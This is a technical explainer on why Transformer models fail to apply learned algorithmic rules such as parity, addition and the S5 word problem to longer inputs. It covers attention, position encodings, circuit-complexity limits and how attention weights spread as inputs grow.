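# Why Transformers struggle to apply learned algorithmic rules to inputs longer than those in training

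## What a Transformer computes and what it means to extend a rule to longer inputs

A Transformer is a neural network that reads a sequence of symbols and predicts what comes next. Nearly all large language models are Transformers or close variants. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. A Transformer that has learned addition from examples can be perfect on numbers of the lengths it was trained on but fail on numbers a few digits longer, although the rule for adding is the same.

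Transformers can sometimes extend a learned rule to longer inputs. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained small models to count upward from one number to another in runs of up to 50, and the models then counted almost perfectly in runs of 100. On addition, and on determining whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones, their models did no better than guessing once inputs were five or more tokens longer than those in training. Any explanation of these failures must also be consistent with the success at counting.

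### The parts of the model

The input is a sequence of tokens. A token is a word or a piece of one in ordinary language models, but usually a single digit, bit or letter in experiments on algorithmic rules. The model replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer consists of self-attention, which moves information between positions, and a feedforward block, which works on each position separately.

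In self-attention, the layer multiplies the vector at position $i$ by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It then computes

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(s_{im})}, \qquad y_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j .$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the attention logit, the raw score for positions $i$ and $j$, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query or key. The middle formula, the softmax, turns the logits into attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$, which are positive and sum to one. The output $y_i$ is the average of the values weighted by $\alpha_{ij}$. The condition $j \le i$ makes the attention causal, meaning that each position draws only on itself and earlier positions.

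If all the logits are equal, each of the $i$ tokens gets weight $1/i$ and the output is the plain average of their values. When those values are 1 for a one and 0 for a zero, this average is the fraction of ones so far. If one logit is far above the rest, nearly all the weight goes to that token, and the layer in effect copies it.

A layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel and adds their outputs to the original vector. The feedforward block then applies $W_2 \max(0, W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$ to each position's vector $x$, using the same learned matrices $W_1, W_2$ and offsets $b_1, b_2$ at every position. This block doesn't move information between positions, but it can transform information that has already arrived, for instance by mapping a count to an answer. After the last layer, the model converts each vector into probabilities for the next token. One run through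 all the layers is called a forward pass. To write a longer answer, the model appends the predicted token and runs another pass.

In these formulas, only the limit $j \le i$ refers to position, so shuffling the tokens before position $i$ does not change the first layer's $y_i$. Most models therefore add a position encoding. Vaswani and colleagues used fixed sine and cosine waves, partly because they thought these might let a model extrapolate to sequences longer than those in training. Absolute position encodings (APE) give each position its own learned vector. Rotary encodings (RoPE) rotate queries and keys by an angle proportional to position, so that the logit depends on position only through the distance $i - j$. ALiBi subtracts from each logit a penalty that grows with distance. Some models have no position encoding (NoPE), so any information they have about order comes from the causal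 limit.

With APE, a model can fail on longer inputs because some position vectors were never trained. If training inputs end at position 50, the vector for position 51 keeps its initial value. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) removed that cause by placing each short input at a random offset inside a longer window, so that training reached every position's vector. Zhou and colleagues also shifted their inputs. Failures in these experiments therefore need another explanation.

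### Parallel layers and running states

An older design, the recurrent network, reads one token at a time and keeps a state, $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$, where $x_t$ is the new token and $f$ is a learned function. To track whether the number of 1s is odd or even, it can use a single bit as its state and flip it at each 1. A thousand tokens require a thousand simple updates in a row.

A Transformer processes all positions of its input at once. Vaswani and colleagues counted this as the main gain in speed, since a self-attention layer needs a constant number of sequential operations, while a recurrent layer needs a number proportional to the input's length. A six-layer Transformer therefore performs six rounds of exchange between positions whether the input has 10 tokens or 10,000. The total arithmetic grows with input length, quadratically in attention, but the extra work happens in parallel.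 The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) accordingly treats the number of layers as a constant and leaves input length out of the model's parameters. Because the same weights apply to an input of any length, a Transformer can extend a rule to longer inputs, but this is hard because those weights have to compress a procedure of any number of steps into the same few rounds.

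Recurrence does not guarantee that a model will handle longer inputs either. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) reports that recurrent models trained on short contexts got rapidly worse at predicting text past the training context. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) proved in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that S4 and Mamba, two designs that look recurrent, share the Transformer's limits on tracking a changing state. Some language models also combine the two designs. Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues (2026) note in *No More Free Lunch* that three quarters of the layers in the Qwen3.5 models are recurrent.

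### Scoring length generalization

Length generalization means applying the same rule correctly to inputs longer than the training length, which is the length of the longest inputs used in training. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) distinguishes it from the usual statistical generalization, to new examples of the same lengths as those in training. A model can handle those new examples perfectly and still fail on longer inputs.

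Most researchers score by exact match, where one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong, and state how far past the training length they test. Huang and colleagues trained on lengths up to 50 and measured accuracy at lengths 101 to 150. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained on lengths 8 to 32 and tested up to 256, eight times the longest training length.

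Exact-match scoring marks an answer wrong if any token is wrong, so scores fall as answers get longer even when the error rate per token stays the same. A model that gets each token right 99 percent of the time, with independent errors, produces a perfect 50-token answer about 61 percent of the time and a perfect 150-token answer about 22 percent of the time. For one-bit answers, exact match is too lenient, because guessing is right half the time. Altabaa and colleagues rescale scores so that guessing counts as zero, and set the pass mark at 90 percent. They count a task as solved if any single trained model passes, out of 27 combinations of model size and position encoding with five random starts each. On one of their tasks, matching brackets nested to any depth, only one random start in one combination passed. A pass by this standard shows that training can find a rule that extends to longer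 inputs, but not that it usually does.

Accepting a longer context window, the maximum number of tokens a model takes in, is different from extending a rule to longer inputs, though the two often go by similar names. Singhal and colleagues fine-tuned a long-context model on inputs shorter than the test inputs. This could work when the task was to find one fact among many documents. It failed on tasks such as finding every pair of contradictory claims, where 100 documents make 4,950 pairs to compare, even though the window was long enough for both kinds of task.

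The other is predicting ordinary text well far into a long window. Researchers usually measure this by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely candidates the model has for the next token, so lower is better. *Train Short, Test Long* (2021), which introduced ALiBi, compared position encodings in models trained on 1,024 tokens. At 1,724 tokens, perplexity had risen from 19.3 to 38.2 with sine and cosine waves but fallen from 18.7 to 18.2 with ALiBi. That is a real success, but ALiBi works by reducing attention to distant words, and much of ordinary text can be predicted from nearby ones, whereas the parity of 1,724 bits depends on every bit.

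Position interpolation slows RoPE's rotations so that a longer input spans the range of angles used in training. In *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026) argue that this helps when the relevant distances grow with the length of the text, as they roughly do in natural language, and can fail when they do not. Some recent work, such as *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026), still uses "length generalization" for text prediction and retrieval beyond the training window, so results under that name are not always comparable.

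### The recurring tasks

A handful of small tasks carry most of the evidence.

| Task | Input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1 0 1 1 0 | 1, since ones outnumber zeros |
| Parity | 1 0 1 1 0 | odd |
| Copying, no repeated tokens | a c d b | a c d b |
| Copying, repeated tokens | a b b a b | a b b a b |
| Addition | 381 + 619 | 1000 |
| Last-write retrieval | w 0 w 1 i 0 r | 1 |
| S5 word problem | A B C D E; swap places 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 4 and 2 | C D E B A |

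Majority and parity both depend on the whole string, but changing one bit always alters the parity and alters the majority only when the count is close. When copying a string with no repeated symbols, a model that has just written c can find the c in the input and write the symbol after it. This method fails when symbols repeat. In the input a b b a b, the three b's are followed by b, a and the end of the string, and only their positions tell them apart. When two numbers are added, the leading digit of the sum can depend on their last digits. For example, 381 + 618 = 999, but 381 + 619 = 1000.

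This report uses the flip-flop form of last-write retrieval, in which *w* means "write the next bit to memory", *i* means "ignore the next bit" and *r* means "read". The answer is the bit after the most recent *w*. In the S5 word problem, the model must find the arrangement of five objects after a sequence of rearrangements. Length is the number of rearrangements, so a longer input has more rearrangements of the same five objects. In some experiments, including those in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), the model must give the arrangement after every step.

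Parity, last-write retrieval and the S5 problem are all state-tracking problems, which require working out the current state after a sequence of updates. Merrill and colleagues describe parity as a light switch that each 1 in the input flips. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts such problems by the programming statements they resemble. Last-write retrieval corresponds to overwriting a variable with a fresh value. Parity corresponds to updating a variable from its old value, as in x = x + 5. The S5 problem, at the top of the hierarchy, corresponds to swapping two variables.

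### What short examples leave open

Suppose a model trains on parity with strings of up to 20 bits. It could solve the task by counting the ones and looking up the count in a learned table with entries for 0 to 20, each marked "odd" or "even". This table gives the right answer for all 2,097,150 strings of 1 to 20 bits, but it has no entry for a count of 21. The correct parity rule and a rule that answers "even" for every count above 20 agree on all of these strings, so even a training set that contains every one of them does not rule out either rule.

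The table would also look better in tests than it deserves. If the counting itself still worked, random strings of 30 bits would have more than 20 ones only about 2 percent of the time, and the model would score near 99 percent. At 40 bits the table would have no entry for 44 percent of strings, and by 60 bits the model would be guessing on almost all of them. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) treats length generalization as empirical confirmation that a Transformer has learned the underlying algorithm. A test at one and a half times the training length would have confirmed the wrong one. (Real models do worse than this imaginary one. Zhou and colleagues argue that a learned sum need not extend to larger numbers than it met in training, in which case the counting fails too.)

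Training on longer examples does not by itself remove the difficulty. Adding every 21-bit string rules out the old table, but a new one with 22 entries still fits the data. A preference for simple rules could favor the flip-the-switch rule, because the table grows with the training length and that rule does not. Huang and colleagues build their theory on an idealized learner with such a preference, and *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) examines whether one can compute a training length sufficient to determine the answers for all longer inputs. But the flip-the-switch rule is simple for a recurrent network because the network can update a running state at each token. A Transformer has no such state within a forward pass, so the simplest rule it can represent may be different.

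### Three explanations for a failure

A Transformer may fail on longer inputs because no single setting of its weights computes the rule at every length. For any one length, a large enough model can store the answers in a table. The S5 word problem seems to be an example of such a rule. Merrill and colleagues show that a Transformer needs more layers to solve it as the input grows, if a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true. In their experiments on closely related rearrangement problems, a one-layer recurrent network learned the task, but Transformers with a fixed number of layers did not.

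Another possibility is that suitable weights exist but training does not find them. The model may learn something like the parity table, or not even that. Altabaa and colleagues found that on parity strings of only eight bits, with 65,536 training examples, accuracy on the training data stayed between 50 and 59 percent. Several theories had predicted that parity would be hard because Transformers cannot express it. Altabaa and colleagues think those theories predicted the difficulty correctly but gave the wrong reason. This seems fair, because a limit on expressing parity across all lengths does not explain trouble at eight bits.

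The remaining possibility is that the model has learned the rule, or something very close to it, but applies it unreliably. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) proved that two layers suffice for last-write retrieval, and their trained Transformers could appear perfect on new samples from the training distribution. They then kept the length at 512 tokens and raised the share of "ignore" instructions from 80 to 98 percent, which puts the last write much further back. The Transformers made scattered errors, as they also did when "ignore" instructions were unusually rare. A one-layer recurrent network made no errors in any of 100 training runs. This experiment varied distance and density rather than length, so it is only indirect evidence about longer inputs, but they also found that rare read errors became more likely with length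 in large pretrained models.

A low score on long inputs is consistent with all three explanations. Proofs can settle what the weights could represent, but only for an idealized model. Accuracy on the training data shows whether learning had already failed at short lengths. A single model that succeeds far beyond its training length is strong evidence against the claim that Transformers cannot represent the rule, but failed training runs cannot prove that claim, however many there are.

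## What a fixed number of layers rules out

The claim that no single setting of a Transformer's weights solves the S5 word problem at every length comes from comparing Transformers with circuits. For more than forty years, complexity theorists have studied circuits that, like a Transformer, take a fixed number of parallel steps however long the input is, and much of what they have learned also applies to Transformers.

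### Circuits of constant depth

A Boolean circuit takes a string of bits, passes it through gates such as AND, OR and NOT, and outputs a bit. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so depth is the number of steps the computation takes with unlimited hardware. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a rule for inputs of every length needs a circuit family, with one circuit for each length $n$. Theorists usually also require the family to be uniform, meaning that one simple procedure can generate the circuit for any $n$.

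Three classes matter here. In all of them the size may grow polynomially with $n$ (like $n^2$ or $n^3$) but no faster.

| Class | Gates | Depth | A problem in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | NOT, and AND and OR with any number of inputs | constant | adding two numbers |
| TC0 | the same, plus majority | constant | parity |
| NC1 | NOT, and AND and OR with two inputs | grows with $\log n$ | S5 word problem |

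TC0 contains AC0, and NC1 contains TC0. AC0 and TC0 differ, because majority is in TC0 but provably not in AC0, as Kolaitis and Sengupta note. Nobody has proved that TC0 and NC1 differ, though theorists usually assume they do.

A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Adding constant inputs turns it into a test of whether at least $k$ of the $n$ bits are ones, for any $k$. A circuit can count the ones by running these tests for every $k$ at once. On 1 0 1 1 0, the tests for one, two and three ones succeed and the test for four fails, so the count is exactly three. To compute parity, the circuit uses an AND gate for each odd $k$ to check for "at least $k$ and not at least $k+1$", and an OR gate to combine the results. The circuit is four gates deep regardless of the number of bits.

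### From a forward pass to a threshold circuit

To show that a Transformer stays within TC0, one builds a constant-depth circuit for each operation in a layer, then connects the circuits in order. The numbers inside the model have to be written as strings of bits. When attention is even over $n$ tokens, each weight is $1/n$, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, or 10 bits for a thousand tokens and 20 for a million. The usual assumption is therefore that each number has $O(\log n)$ bits, meaning at most a constant multiple of $\log n$. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that with a fixed number of bits, a model cannot attend evenly to ever longer inputs, and what it can compute shrinks to AC0.

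Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, collects the circuits that the construction needs. For one layer it goes as follows.

1. Each entry of a query, key or value is a sum of products. TC0 contains both multiplication and the addition of many numbers.
2. Each attention logit is a sum of products too. There are up to $n^2$ logits, but the circuit computes them side by side, so they add size and no depth.
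3. To compute $\exp(s)$, the circuit writes $s$ as $k \log 2 + r$ with $r$ between 0 and $\log 2$, adds up enough terms of the Taylor series for $\exp(r)$, and multiplies the result by $2^k$.
4. The denominator of the softmax is a sum of up to $n$ exponentials. Adding two numbers takes only AND, OR and NOT gates, but adding $n$ numbers in constant depth takes majority gates.
5. The circuit divides each exponential by that sum, multiplies it by the value vector and adds up the results.
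6. The feedforward block needs only sums, products and a comparison with zero.

Most Transformers also rescale their vectors, which requires a square root, and another Taylor series handles that.

If the circuit for one layer has depth $c$, a model with $L$ layers is a circuit of depth about $cL$, and neither $c$ nor $L$ depends on the input. For example, if $c$ were 30, a six-layer model would be a circuit about 180 gates deep, whether the input had 10 tokens or 10 million. A longer input makes the circuit wider but not deeper, so one forward pass of a fixed Transformer is a TC0 computation.

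### Weaker assumptions, same limit

The earliest proof of this kind, in Hahn's (2019) *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, used a much cruder model of attention called hard attention, in which each head takes its value only from the highest-scoring position. Hahn showed that fixing a small share of the input bits can stop nearly all the rest from affecting such a model's output. Some bits, set to the right value, get the top score from many heads. With those bits fixed, lower-scoring positions can't affect those heads, so each vector in the first layer depends on only a few inputs. The same argument then applies to each later layer in turn.

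The output then depends on at most $c$ of the remaining bits, where $c$ does not grow with input length. If the input has 10,000 bits, the proof fixes a tenth of them, and $c$ is 50, then at least 8,950 of the 9,000 remaining bits have no effect on the output. Flipping any one of these changes the parity, so the model must be wrong either before or after the flip. The argument holds for any weight size and numerical precision, and it doesn't depend on any conjecture. It doesn't apply to rules where a few symbols can determine the answer. For example, a hard-attention model can check that a string contains only ones, because a head can attend to a zero at any position.

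Hahn proved that hard-attention models cannot check whether brackets balance. Chiang notes that later researchers found softmax Transformers can, so the limit came from hard attention, which is a simplification. Softmax attention can average over many positions, which makes counting possible.

Researchers then moved to more realistic models one assumption at a time. In 2022 William Merrill, Ashish Sabharwal and Noah Smith placed saturated attention in TC0. In saturated attention, a head divides its weight equally among all positions tied for the highest score, so it can average. The following year Merrill and Sabharwal covered ordinary softmax attention with $O(\log n)$ bits, and tightened the result until the circuit families were uniform in a strict sense. (In a DLOGTIME-uniform family, a procedure can answer any question about the circuit for length $n$ in time proportional to $\log n$.)

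More precision might still have given Transformers more power, since a Transformer on paper uses real numbers. Chiang ruled out most of this possibility by showing that softmax Transformers remain in TC0 even if the number of bits per number grows polynomially with the input length, which would allow a million bits per number for a thousand tokens. The hard part of the proof is adding floating-point numbers of very different sizes, because writing out their exact sum could take exponentially many bits. Chiang's circuit groups numbers of similar size into blocks, adds each block exactly, and then needs only the two largest block sums to round the total correctly. For saturated attention with rational weights and no rescaling step, the proof needs no approximation. A fixed number of layers therefore limits a Transformer even when its arithmetic is far more precise than any hardware provides.

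### What follows if TC0 and NC1 differ

David Barrington proved in 1989 that the S5 word problem is complete for NC1, as *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) recounts. This means that the problem is in NC1 and that very simple circuits can translate every other NC1 problem into it. If TC0 circuits could solve the S5 word problem, they could therefore solve every problem in NC1, and the two classes would be the same. If the classes differ, no Transformer with a fixed number of layers solves the S5 word problem at every length.

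The rearrangements of four objects form a solvable group, which means they can be broken down into parts in which order doesn't matter. Counting is enough for those parts. Five is the smallest number of objects whose rearrangements do not form a solvable group, and the obstacle already appears in A5, the 60 rearrangements that take an even number of swaps.

Boolean formula evaluation is also complete for NC1. The input is a formula such as (0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1), and the task is to say whether it is true. Chiang notes that a Transformer can, by contrast, check that the formula is well formed, which amounts to matching brackets. Every rule that needs only a finite number of states either is complete for NC1 or lies in a class within TC0, and a saturated-attention model with suitable position encodings can compute any rule in the second group. Whether softmax models can also compute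 every rule in the second group is still open, according to *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*. Some other architectures don't have the S5 limit. The same paper reports that one version of GDN, a recurrent layer, can solve any state-tracking problem with finitely many states using a fixed number of bits, so a model that mixes such layers with attention can too.

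The conditional result is a worst-case one: it guarantees that every fixed-depth model gets some long inputs wrong, but it doesn't rule out 99.9 percent accuracy. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) give a stronger version that bounds the average accuracy of any TC0 circuit. For long random sequences from A5, the bound is about 1 in 60, barely above guessing. For S5, it stays a fixed distance below 100 percent. These bounds must rest on the same assumption, since a TC0 circuit would solve both problems perfectly if TC0 equaled NC1.

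The assumption that TC0 differs from NC1 is unproven. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that researchers have not even ruled out that TC0 contains every problem solvable in polynomial time, which would be far more surprising than TC0 equaling NC1. Open problems in complexity theory have been solved quickly of late, and in November 2026 Anthropic released a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP. But the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that the proof supplies no technique for separating traditional complexity classes. *Learning to Read Events*, from the same month, still presents the S5 limit as conditional on the assumption.

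### A limit that needs no conjecture

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves a limit for multi-layer models without assuming anything about TC0. The task is a chain of lookups in a series of tables. Each lookup uses the previous result and a new piece of a query that comes at the end of the input. The tables appear in reverse order, starting with the table for the final lookup, which is also the largest.

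Causal attention makes this order difficult. The positions that hold the first table cannot receive anything from later positions, so they cannot work out in advance which entry the final lookup will need. They also cannot pass the whole table on, because what one layer can move between two parts of the input is limited by the number of heads $H$, the size of each head $d$ and the number of bits $p$. Chen and colleagues proved that $L$ layers cannot complete a chain of $L$ lookups if

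$$H d p \le n^{2^{-4L}} .$$

With one more layer the task becomes easy, and a model whose size grows only with a power of $\log n$ can do it.

This bound rules out almost no models of realistic size. With two layers and a million tokens, the right-hand side is about 1.06, so the theorem excludes only a model with one head, one dimension and one-bit numbers. The theorem matters for theory because it was the first to prove, without relying on conjectures, that a multi-layer decoder (a model with causal attention) can have too few layers for a task. It doesn't settle S5, because the hard task changes with $L$ and each one can be solved by adding a layer. Chen and colleagues show that a comparable bound for models whose positions can attend in both directions would imply a breakthrough in circuit complexity, so it would be much harder to prove.

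### How far a given depth reaches

All these results concern inputs that grow without limit. At any particular length, a model can save depth by composing rearrangements in pairs. For eight rearrangements $g_1, \dots, g_8$, the grouping is

$$\big((g_1 g_2)(g_3 g_4)\big)\,\big((g_5 g_6)(g_7 g_8)\big).$$

The first round computes the four inner pairs at the same time. The second joins them into two groups of four, and the third gives the answer. Grouping doesn't change the result as long as the order stays the same. For 1,024 rearrangements, ten rounds replace 1,023 steps in a row. Five objects have 120 possible arrangements, so each composition is a lookup in a table with $120 \times 120 = 14{,}400$ entries. A feedforward block can store that table, and attention can fetch the partner. (The same scheme shows why the problem is in NC1, since each lookup takes a fixed number of two-input gates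 and there are about $\log_2 n$ rounds.)

If each round took one layer, six layers would cover 64 rearrangements. If each round took four layers, an 80-layer model would have 20 rounds, enough for 1,048,576 rearrangements. The S5 theorem is therefore compatible with a deep model that handles every sequence anyone is likely to give it. Suitable weights exist for an 80-layer model to track a few dozen swaps, so a failure at that length must have another cause.

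A model could solve S5 at every length if its depth grew with the logarithm of the input length, adding one round each time the input doubled. Going from a thousand rearrangements to a million would only double the number of rounds. Merrill and Sabharwal analyze models of this kind in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025).

Trained models handle longer sequences when they have more layers. He and colleagues trained small Transformers on A5 sequences of 8 to 128 elements and had them answer without writing out steps. Accuracy collapsed at 16 elements with two layers and at 64 with four, while the eight-layer model still scored 88.6 percent at 64. The models kept the running result correct for about 8 elements with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. Pairwise composition would multiply this length by 4 from two layers to four, which is close to the measured gain, and by 16 from four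 layers to eight. The experiment couldn't have shown a sixteenfold gain because its longest sequences had only 128 elements.

He and colleagues supplied the correct running result at every position during training, so they conclude that a weak training signal did not cause the collapse. That makes depth a plausible cause, but the models also did poorly on A4 × Z5, which a constant-depth circuit can track perfectly at any length because it is solvable. This group has 60 states, like A5, and combines the even rearrangements of four objects with a counter that wraps around at five. At 128 elements, the models got only a quarter of the answers right, the score a model would get by counting what can be counted and guessing the rest. He and colleagues attribute this to training never finding the circuit for the remaining part. Part of the failure on A5 could have the same cause.

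The S5 results in *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) are also hard to attribute to depth. Transformers with two and six layers got at most 14.4 percent of strings right at length 40, which was within the training range. Composing 40 rearrangements in pairs takes six rounds, so a six-layer model is at worst slightly too shallow. A looped Transformer had plenty of depth because it repeated the same block of layers once per symbol. It reached 68.2 percent at length 40 but got no string of length 100 or more entirely right.

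### Failures that depth cannot explain

Parity, addition, copying and sorting all have circuits of constant depth. The parity circuit above counts the ones. To add two binary numbers, a circuit can find all the carries in parallel rather than one digit at a time, because a carry arrives at a position exactly when some lower position has two ones and every position in between has at least one. Copying needs only a wire from each input position to the matching output position. To sort distinct numbers, a circuit compares all pairs, counts how many numbers are smaller than each one, and uses that count as the number's place in the output.

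Zhou and colleagues' models fell to chance accuracy on parity and addition when inputs were only slightly longer than those in training. The S5 argument does not apply to either task, so a proof that TC0 and NC1 differ would not explain these failures.

Parity is in TC0, but that alone doesn't show that a single Transformer can compute it for inputs of every length. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a proof that Transformers with $O(\log n)$ bits can compute everything in TC0, but there the vectors grow with the input, so each length may need a larger model. Chiang's result on finite-state rules shows that a single Transformer can compute parity at every length, at least with saturated attention and suitable position encodings. Real models use a fixed number of bits, which in theory confines them to AC0, a class that doesn't include parity. But a 32-bit floating-point number can represent every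 whole number up to about 16 million exactly, so running out of bits doesn't explain a failure at 25 or 50 tokens.

Circuit classes also leave out most of what length generalization involves. A family can use very different circuits at lengths 50 and 51, and even a uniform family only needs a single procedure that generates all its circuits. The definition doesn't require that examples up to length 50 be enough to determine what to do at 51, or that training find weights that work at both lengths.

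Hahn's early work offers one clue about parity. Besides the proof for hard attention, Hahn argued that with softmax attention, a single token has less and less influence on the output as the input grows, but flipping any single bit changes the parity.

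## How attention weights spread as the input grows

The influence of a single token fades because softmax divides a fixed total of attention among all the tokens in the input. Suppose a head needs one particular token, and that token's attention logit is higher than each of the other $n-1$ logits by the same amount $d$. Its attention weight is then

$$w = \frac{e^d}{e^d + n - 1}.$$

With $d = 5$, the weight is about 0.75 among 50 tokens, 0.23 among 500 and 0.03 among 5,000. From 150 tokens on, the irrelevant tokens together outweigh the relevant one, although its logit is as high as ever. Solving for $d$ gives the advantage that the token needs:

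$$d = \log(n-1) + \log\frac{w}{1-w}.$$

To keep a weight of 0.75, the logit gap $d$ must be about 5.0 at 50 tokens, 7.3 at 500 and 9.6 at 5,000. Every tenfold increase in length adds about 2.3 to the required gap. This growth is slow, but a trained model's logits don't automatically grow with input length.

The formula implies that $1/w$ rises linearly with $n$, and trained models roughly follow it. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) reports linear fits with $R^2$ between 0.91 and 0.94 for heads that look one, two or three tokens back.

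In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved that this spreading is unavoidable under fairly general conditions. If the vocabulary is finite and every layer is a continuous function, the logits stay within fixed bounds at any input length $n$, so every attention weight eventually shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. How soon this matters depends on the gap between a head's highest and lowest logits. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the gap in Google's Gemma 2B model averaged 5.7 across heads. A head with that gap can give at most 7 percent of its weight to any one of 4,000 tokens. The widest gap was 14.8, enough to keep 75 percent of the weight on one token among some 870,000, so some heads can stay sharp at any realistic length, though most can't.

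Veličković and colleagues also trained a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Accuracy was 98.6 percent at 16 items, 89.7 at 128, 53.8 at 1,024 and 12.4 at 16,384. It fell partly because the attention weights spread over more items. The largest items are also closer together in bigger sets, so the wrong item more often gets the highest logit, an error that sharper attention cannot correct.

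### How far one token can move the output

Hahn showed that this dilution limits how much one token can affect a model's output. Changing a token can greatly change the vector at its own position, but it affects other positions only through attention. If no logit exceeds $A$ in absolute value, the weight on the changed token is at most $e^{2A}/(n-1)$, so after one layer the vectors at other positions have changed by an amount of order $1/n$. In the next layer, each position averages over the changed token, again with a weight of order $1/n$, and over other positions that have themselves changed by order $1/n$, so the total change is still of order $1/n$. With a fixed number of layers and bounded weights, changing one token other than the last therefore changes the final output by only $O(1/n)$.

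In the parity task, two strings that differ in one bit have opposite answers, but the model's outputs for them get closer together as the input length $n$ grows. Its probabilities for "odd" and "even" therefore both move towards one half. A recurrent network does not have this limitation, because flipping one bit can flip its state however long the input is.

Hahn's result limits a model's confidence, not its accuracy. A model that gives "odd" a probability of 50.1 percent for every odd string and 49.9 percent for every even one is always right. The result also doesn't explain why parity in particular is hard. Hahn and Rofin (2024) point out in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that the result applies equally to FIRST, the task of reporting a string's first bit, which Transformers learn well.

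These tasks differ in sensitivity. The sensitivity of a function at a given string is the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped alone, and its average sensitivity is the mean over all strings of length $n$. The average is $n$ for parity and 1 for FIRST, while for majority it grows only with $\sqrt{n}$. At 101 bits, it is 101 for parity and about 8 for majority, and for 84 percent of strings no single flip changes the majority. At 10,001 bits, the averages are 10,001 and about 80.

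### A Transformer that computes parity

In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) constructed a two-layer Transformer that computes parity with softmax attention. It produces its answer at an extra token before the string, at position 0.

1. The first layer attends evenly to all $n$ tokens, which gives $k/n$, where $k$ is the number of ones.
2. The position encoding supplies $i/n$ at position $i$. The feedforward block compares this with $k/n$ and places a mark at the one position where they agree, position $k$.
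3. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and another gives more to even ones. The difference between what they collect is positive if the mark is at an odd position and negative if it is at an even one.

For 1 0 1 1 0, which has three 1s, the mark lands on position 3, so the answer is odd. The model classified random strings of up to 1,000 bits perfectly, but with the tiny margins that Hahn's result implies. When $n$ is even, the final number is at most $2/n^2$, or two millionths for a thousand tokens. Layer normalization, which rescales each vector by its standard deviation, can magnify this number enough to reach any level of confidence. In practice, implementations add a small constant to avoid division by zero, which brings Hahn's limit back.

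The encoding $i/n$ is awkward because it changes with the length of the input. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) removes it but needs a third layer. The construction in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) needs four layers, but it uses ordinary softmax and causal attention, no layer normalization, and position encodings that don't depend on the input's length. A fixed softmax Transformer can therefore represent parity at every length. The paper also proves that one layer, which is enough for majority, can't compute parity, because the average sensitivity of a one-layer Transformer grows at most slightly faster than $\sqrt{n}$.

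Chiang and Cholak could not get a Transformer to learn parity, whatever settings they tried. They then varied a single weight in their own construction, the one that computes $k/n$. Near the correct value of 1, the loss oscillated so fast that gradient descent would be unlikely to recover that value. The loss oscillates because small errors in the weight can flip the answer. If the weight is 0.2 percent too high and the string has 500 ones, the construction marks position 501 instead of 500 and gives the wrong parity. With more ones, an even smaller error is enough.

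### Why training misses the solution

Hahn and Rofin proved that every Transformer that computes a highly sensitive function is fragile in this way. Without layer normalization, each token's influence shrinks with $1/n$, so the model has to make up for it somewhere. Layer normalization can do this by dividing a vector whose entries are nearly equal by their very small standard deviation. Let $B$ be the resulting magnification, multiplied across layers, and $C$ a constant that grows with the size of the model's weights. For a model with $H$ heads and average sensitivity $as_n$,

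$$C \cdot \mathbb{E}[B^2] \;\ge\; \frac{as_n}{\sqrt{n \log n}} - \frac{H}{n}.$$

For parity, the right-hand side grows almost as fast as $\sqrt{n}$, so the weights or the magnification must keep growing with input length. The right-hand side doesn't grow for majority or FIRST.

Large magnification requires entries that almost cancel, and a small random change to the weights usually spoils the cancellation, so sensitivity drops sharply. Hahn and Rofin showed that if the model is wide, even a tiny random change to the weights alters a yes-or-no output, coded as $+1$ or $-1$, by a mean square of at least about $as_n/n$ on long enough inputs. For parity this is 1, the same error as a model that always outputs zero. For majority the bound falls to zero as inputs get longer. A solution for parity therefore sits in a sharp minimum, where a small change to the weights in almost any direction makes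 the loss much worse. If training ends slightly off the exact solution, the model may still be right at the training length but will fail on long enough inputs.

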